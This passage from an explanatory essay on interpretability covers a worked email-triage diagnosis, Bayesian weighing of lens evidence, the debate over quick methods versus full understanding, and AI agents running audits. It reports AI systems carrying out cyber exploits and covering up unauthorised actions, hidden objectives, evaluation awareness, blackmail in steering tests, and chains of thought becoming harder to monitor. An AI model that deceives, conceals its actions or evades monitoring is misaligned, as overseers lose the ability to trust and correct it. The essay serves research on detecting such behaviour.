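2. **Changing the prompt (90 minutes).** Removing greetings, thanks and signatures makes no difference, and neither does shortening the emails. At the two-hour limit, the researcher stops and spends five minutes listing explanations. One is that the model treats the problem as already solved. The researcher gives this a 20% chance.
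3. **Jacobian lens (20 minutes).** On missed emails that the researcher hadn't used before, "fixed" and "solved" rank high in the middle layers at the end of the text. The researcher rereads the emails and notices that many customers mention a temporary workaround, such as restarting the server by hand every hour.
4. **Matched pairs (one hour).** A language model writes 30 pairs of urgent emails that differ in one sentence. One version mentions a workaround, and the other says when the problem began. The model misses 22 of the emails with a workaround and 4 of those without.
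5. **Patching (two hours).** The researcher takes the 26 emails without a workaround that the model sorted correctly, and patches in the middle-layer activations from the end of the workaround sentence. The answer changes to "not urgent" in 15 cases. Patching from a reworded email that also lacks a workaround changes it in one.

The company could stop after the fourth step and add a line to the prompt saying that an email can be urgent even if the customer has a workaround. The fifth step is only necessary to support a claim about the model's internals. The lens saved time here, but reading the missed emails more carefully might also have revealed the workarounds.

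### How much one reading should count

In the third step, the researcher starts by giving the guess a 20% chance of being right. Suppose words like "fixed" appear in the lens in 60% of cases where such a guess is right and 15% of cases where it is wrong. Out of 100 such guesses, 20 are right, and the words appear for 12 of them. The other 80 are wrong, and the words appear for 12 of those. So if the words appear, the chance that the guess is right rises to 12/24, or 50%.

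The same calculation is shorter with odds:

odds after = odds before × (0.60 / 0.15) = 0.25 × 4 = 1

If the words hadn't appeared, the chance would have fallen to 8/76, or about 11%.

The researcher might now try the R-lens to check the Jacobian lens's reading, but the two lenses may share errors because they decode the same activations from the same emails through the same unembedding matrix. If "fixed" appears only because customers write "please fix this", for example, it will probably appear in both. Suppose the R-lens repeats the Jacobian lens's reading in 90% of cases where the guess is right and 70% where it is wrong. Seeing the same words again would then multiply the odds by only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and raise the chance that the guess is right from 50% to 56%. If the R-lens were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the Jacobian lens's, the same result would multiply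 the odds by another factor of 4 and raise the chance to 80%.

The matched pairs don't depend on a lens. If a difference that large would appear for 70% of right guesses and 10% of wrong ones, whatever the lens showed, then finding one multiplies the odds that the guess is right by 7, raising the probability from 50% to 88%. After one reading, a different kind of evidence is usually more useful than a similar reading.

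In practice, the researcher has to estimate the 15% using control prompts. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an autoencoder to look for a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested. The autoencoder also flagged 4% of ordinary deployment transcripts, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*. A rate of 6% on an evaluation would therefore be weak evidence of suspicion, and 40% would be much stronger.

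The calculation also assumes that the researcher chose the words to look for beforehand. If the researcher had only noticed "fixed" while looking through thousands of readings, the 15% would be far too low.

### Quick methods or full understanding

Google DeepMind's advice is part of a larger argument about what the field should do. The team had aimed to reverse-engineer networks almost completely, but now thinks an additional researcher would usually achieve more by working on safety problems with proxy tasks than by pursuing that goal. Its reasons include the error that remains when learned dictionaries reconstruct a model's activations, the way networks compensate when researchers ablate a component, and the complexity of behaviour that unfolds over many sampled tokens and tool calls.

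Leo Gao (2025) made the opposite case four days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao is on OpenAI's interpretability team but was giving his personal opinion. He compares quick methods to debugging a program with print statements, each of which gives a few bits of information that may mislead. Full understanding, he says, would be like using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that a fix nobody understands may stop working without warning, especially on future models that differ from today's.

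As evidence of progress, Gao points to his team's work on sparse circuits. The published circuit for the Mary and John task has more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and leaves out the MLPs. The newer method explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, it trains new models to be sparse and doesn't explain existing ones, which Gao acknowledges makes the comparison harder. He also writes that every current technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding yet devised.

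One commenter replied that no human could keep all the detail of a large model in mind, and that being certain about even one answer would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. The commenter saw little reason to call the goal ambitious if it is only to get more reliable answers than quick methods give. This is a good objection to full understanding as a goal, but a weaker one to the debugger argument, since a programmer can find a bug without understanding the whole program.

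Another objection, which Google DeepMind accepts, is that a proxy task can diverge from the goal it stands for. For example, a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception. DeepMind has a similar worry about the auditing game in which human teams looked for a model's hidden objective. The teams could search training data that contained some obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions "amounted to a fancy semantic search".

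Relying on proxy tasks too early can also prevent discoveries. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the steering work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, finds objective tests useful at the end of a project but not much help during it. That work began because the team was curious what would happen if the model believed it was in deployment. Several vectors stopped the model from voicing suspicion without leading to blackmail, and choosing vectors by how much blackmail they caused would have spoiled the measurement. Another project began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and went on for a month or two without a clear goal, so a strict two-week limit could have ended it too soon. The researchers eventually found that the main direction of variation seemed to represent the assistant persona, which gave them the idea of testing whether holding that direction high would make a model harder to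 jailbreak.

Google DeepMind answers that Lindsey's team can relax the limits because it has early access to new models and unusually good judgement about what to pursue. This seems fair, but it also means the limits substitute for judgement and matter less as a researcher's judgement improves. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that planning for impact steers people away from the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted the uses of theirs. The DeepMind team agrees that part of the field should follow its curiosity, but thinks too many researchers already do.

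In 2026, Cammarata retrained an early image model with newer architectural features, keeping the model size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% of those in the new version are. He calls it the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. This is encouraging for the goal of fully understanding neural networks, though an image classifier is much simpler than a frontier language model.

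Anthropic has moved closer to DeepMind's position. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term programme to understand networks fully. It now gives more weight to work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic science on how models think and generalise.

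Lindsey gives urgency as a reason. Claude models and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, so investigators need to know what a model was thinking when it acted. Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading the chain of thought takes minutes, so it is still the right place to start, but a researcher who finds nothing there should now turn to the activations sooner.

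The dispute matters less than it seems when the goal is to explain one puzzling behaviour. Google DeepMind suspects that some clear structure in a network accounts for the main factors in its behaviour, and that a long tail of messier rules also affects performance. Quick methods have mostly succeeded with the clear structure. They may be enough to explain why a model misfiled an email, but Gao is probably right that combining them won't fully explain the model.

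### Handing the search to agents

By December 2025, Google DeepMind counted it as one of the field's successes that researchers had made some investigations systematic enough for AI agents to run. Agents can now work through most of the table above, including writing matched prompts, fitting probes, sweeping steering strengths and reading lens outputs at every position. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents natural language autoencoders, and the agents carried out audits from start to finish. Cammarata wants to use agents to test explanations of neurons and circuits at scale, and one supporter of Gao's position hopes that automation will eventually make full understanding possible.

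Agents are less reliable at deciding what a result means. In *AuditBench*, the agent often had a good clue but didn't follow it up. In another test, an agent that could run experiments did no better on six published circuits than a single call to the same model. Both tests used models that are at least a year old, so current agents may well do better.

Agents reduce the time each method takes, which weakens the case for trying only one or two. But they produce many more false leads. Suppose an agent checks 40 guesses with the same error rates as the lens in the example, and 20% of the guesses are right. It will report about ten successes, and about five of those will be wrong. The researcher can guard against this by hiding half the prompts from the agent until it has made its predictions.

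Mistakes in the code are another risk. In 2025, Nanda advised researchers to rewrite key experiments by hand if a language model had written most of the code. Models have since become much better at programming, but a bug can still produce a result that looks like a discovery. A quick safeguard is to include a check with a known answer in every experiment. For example, the logit lens should match the model's real output at the last layer.
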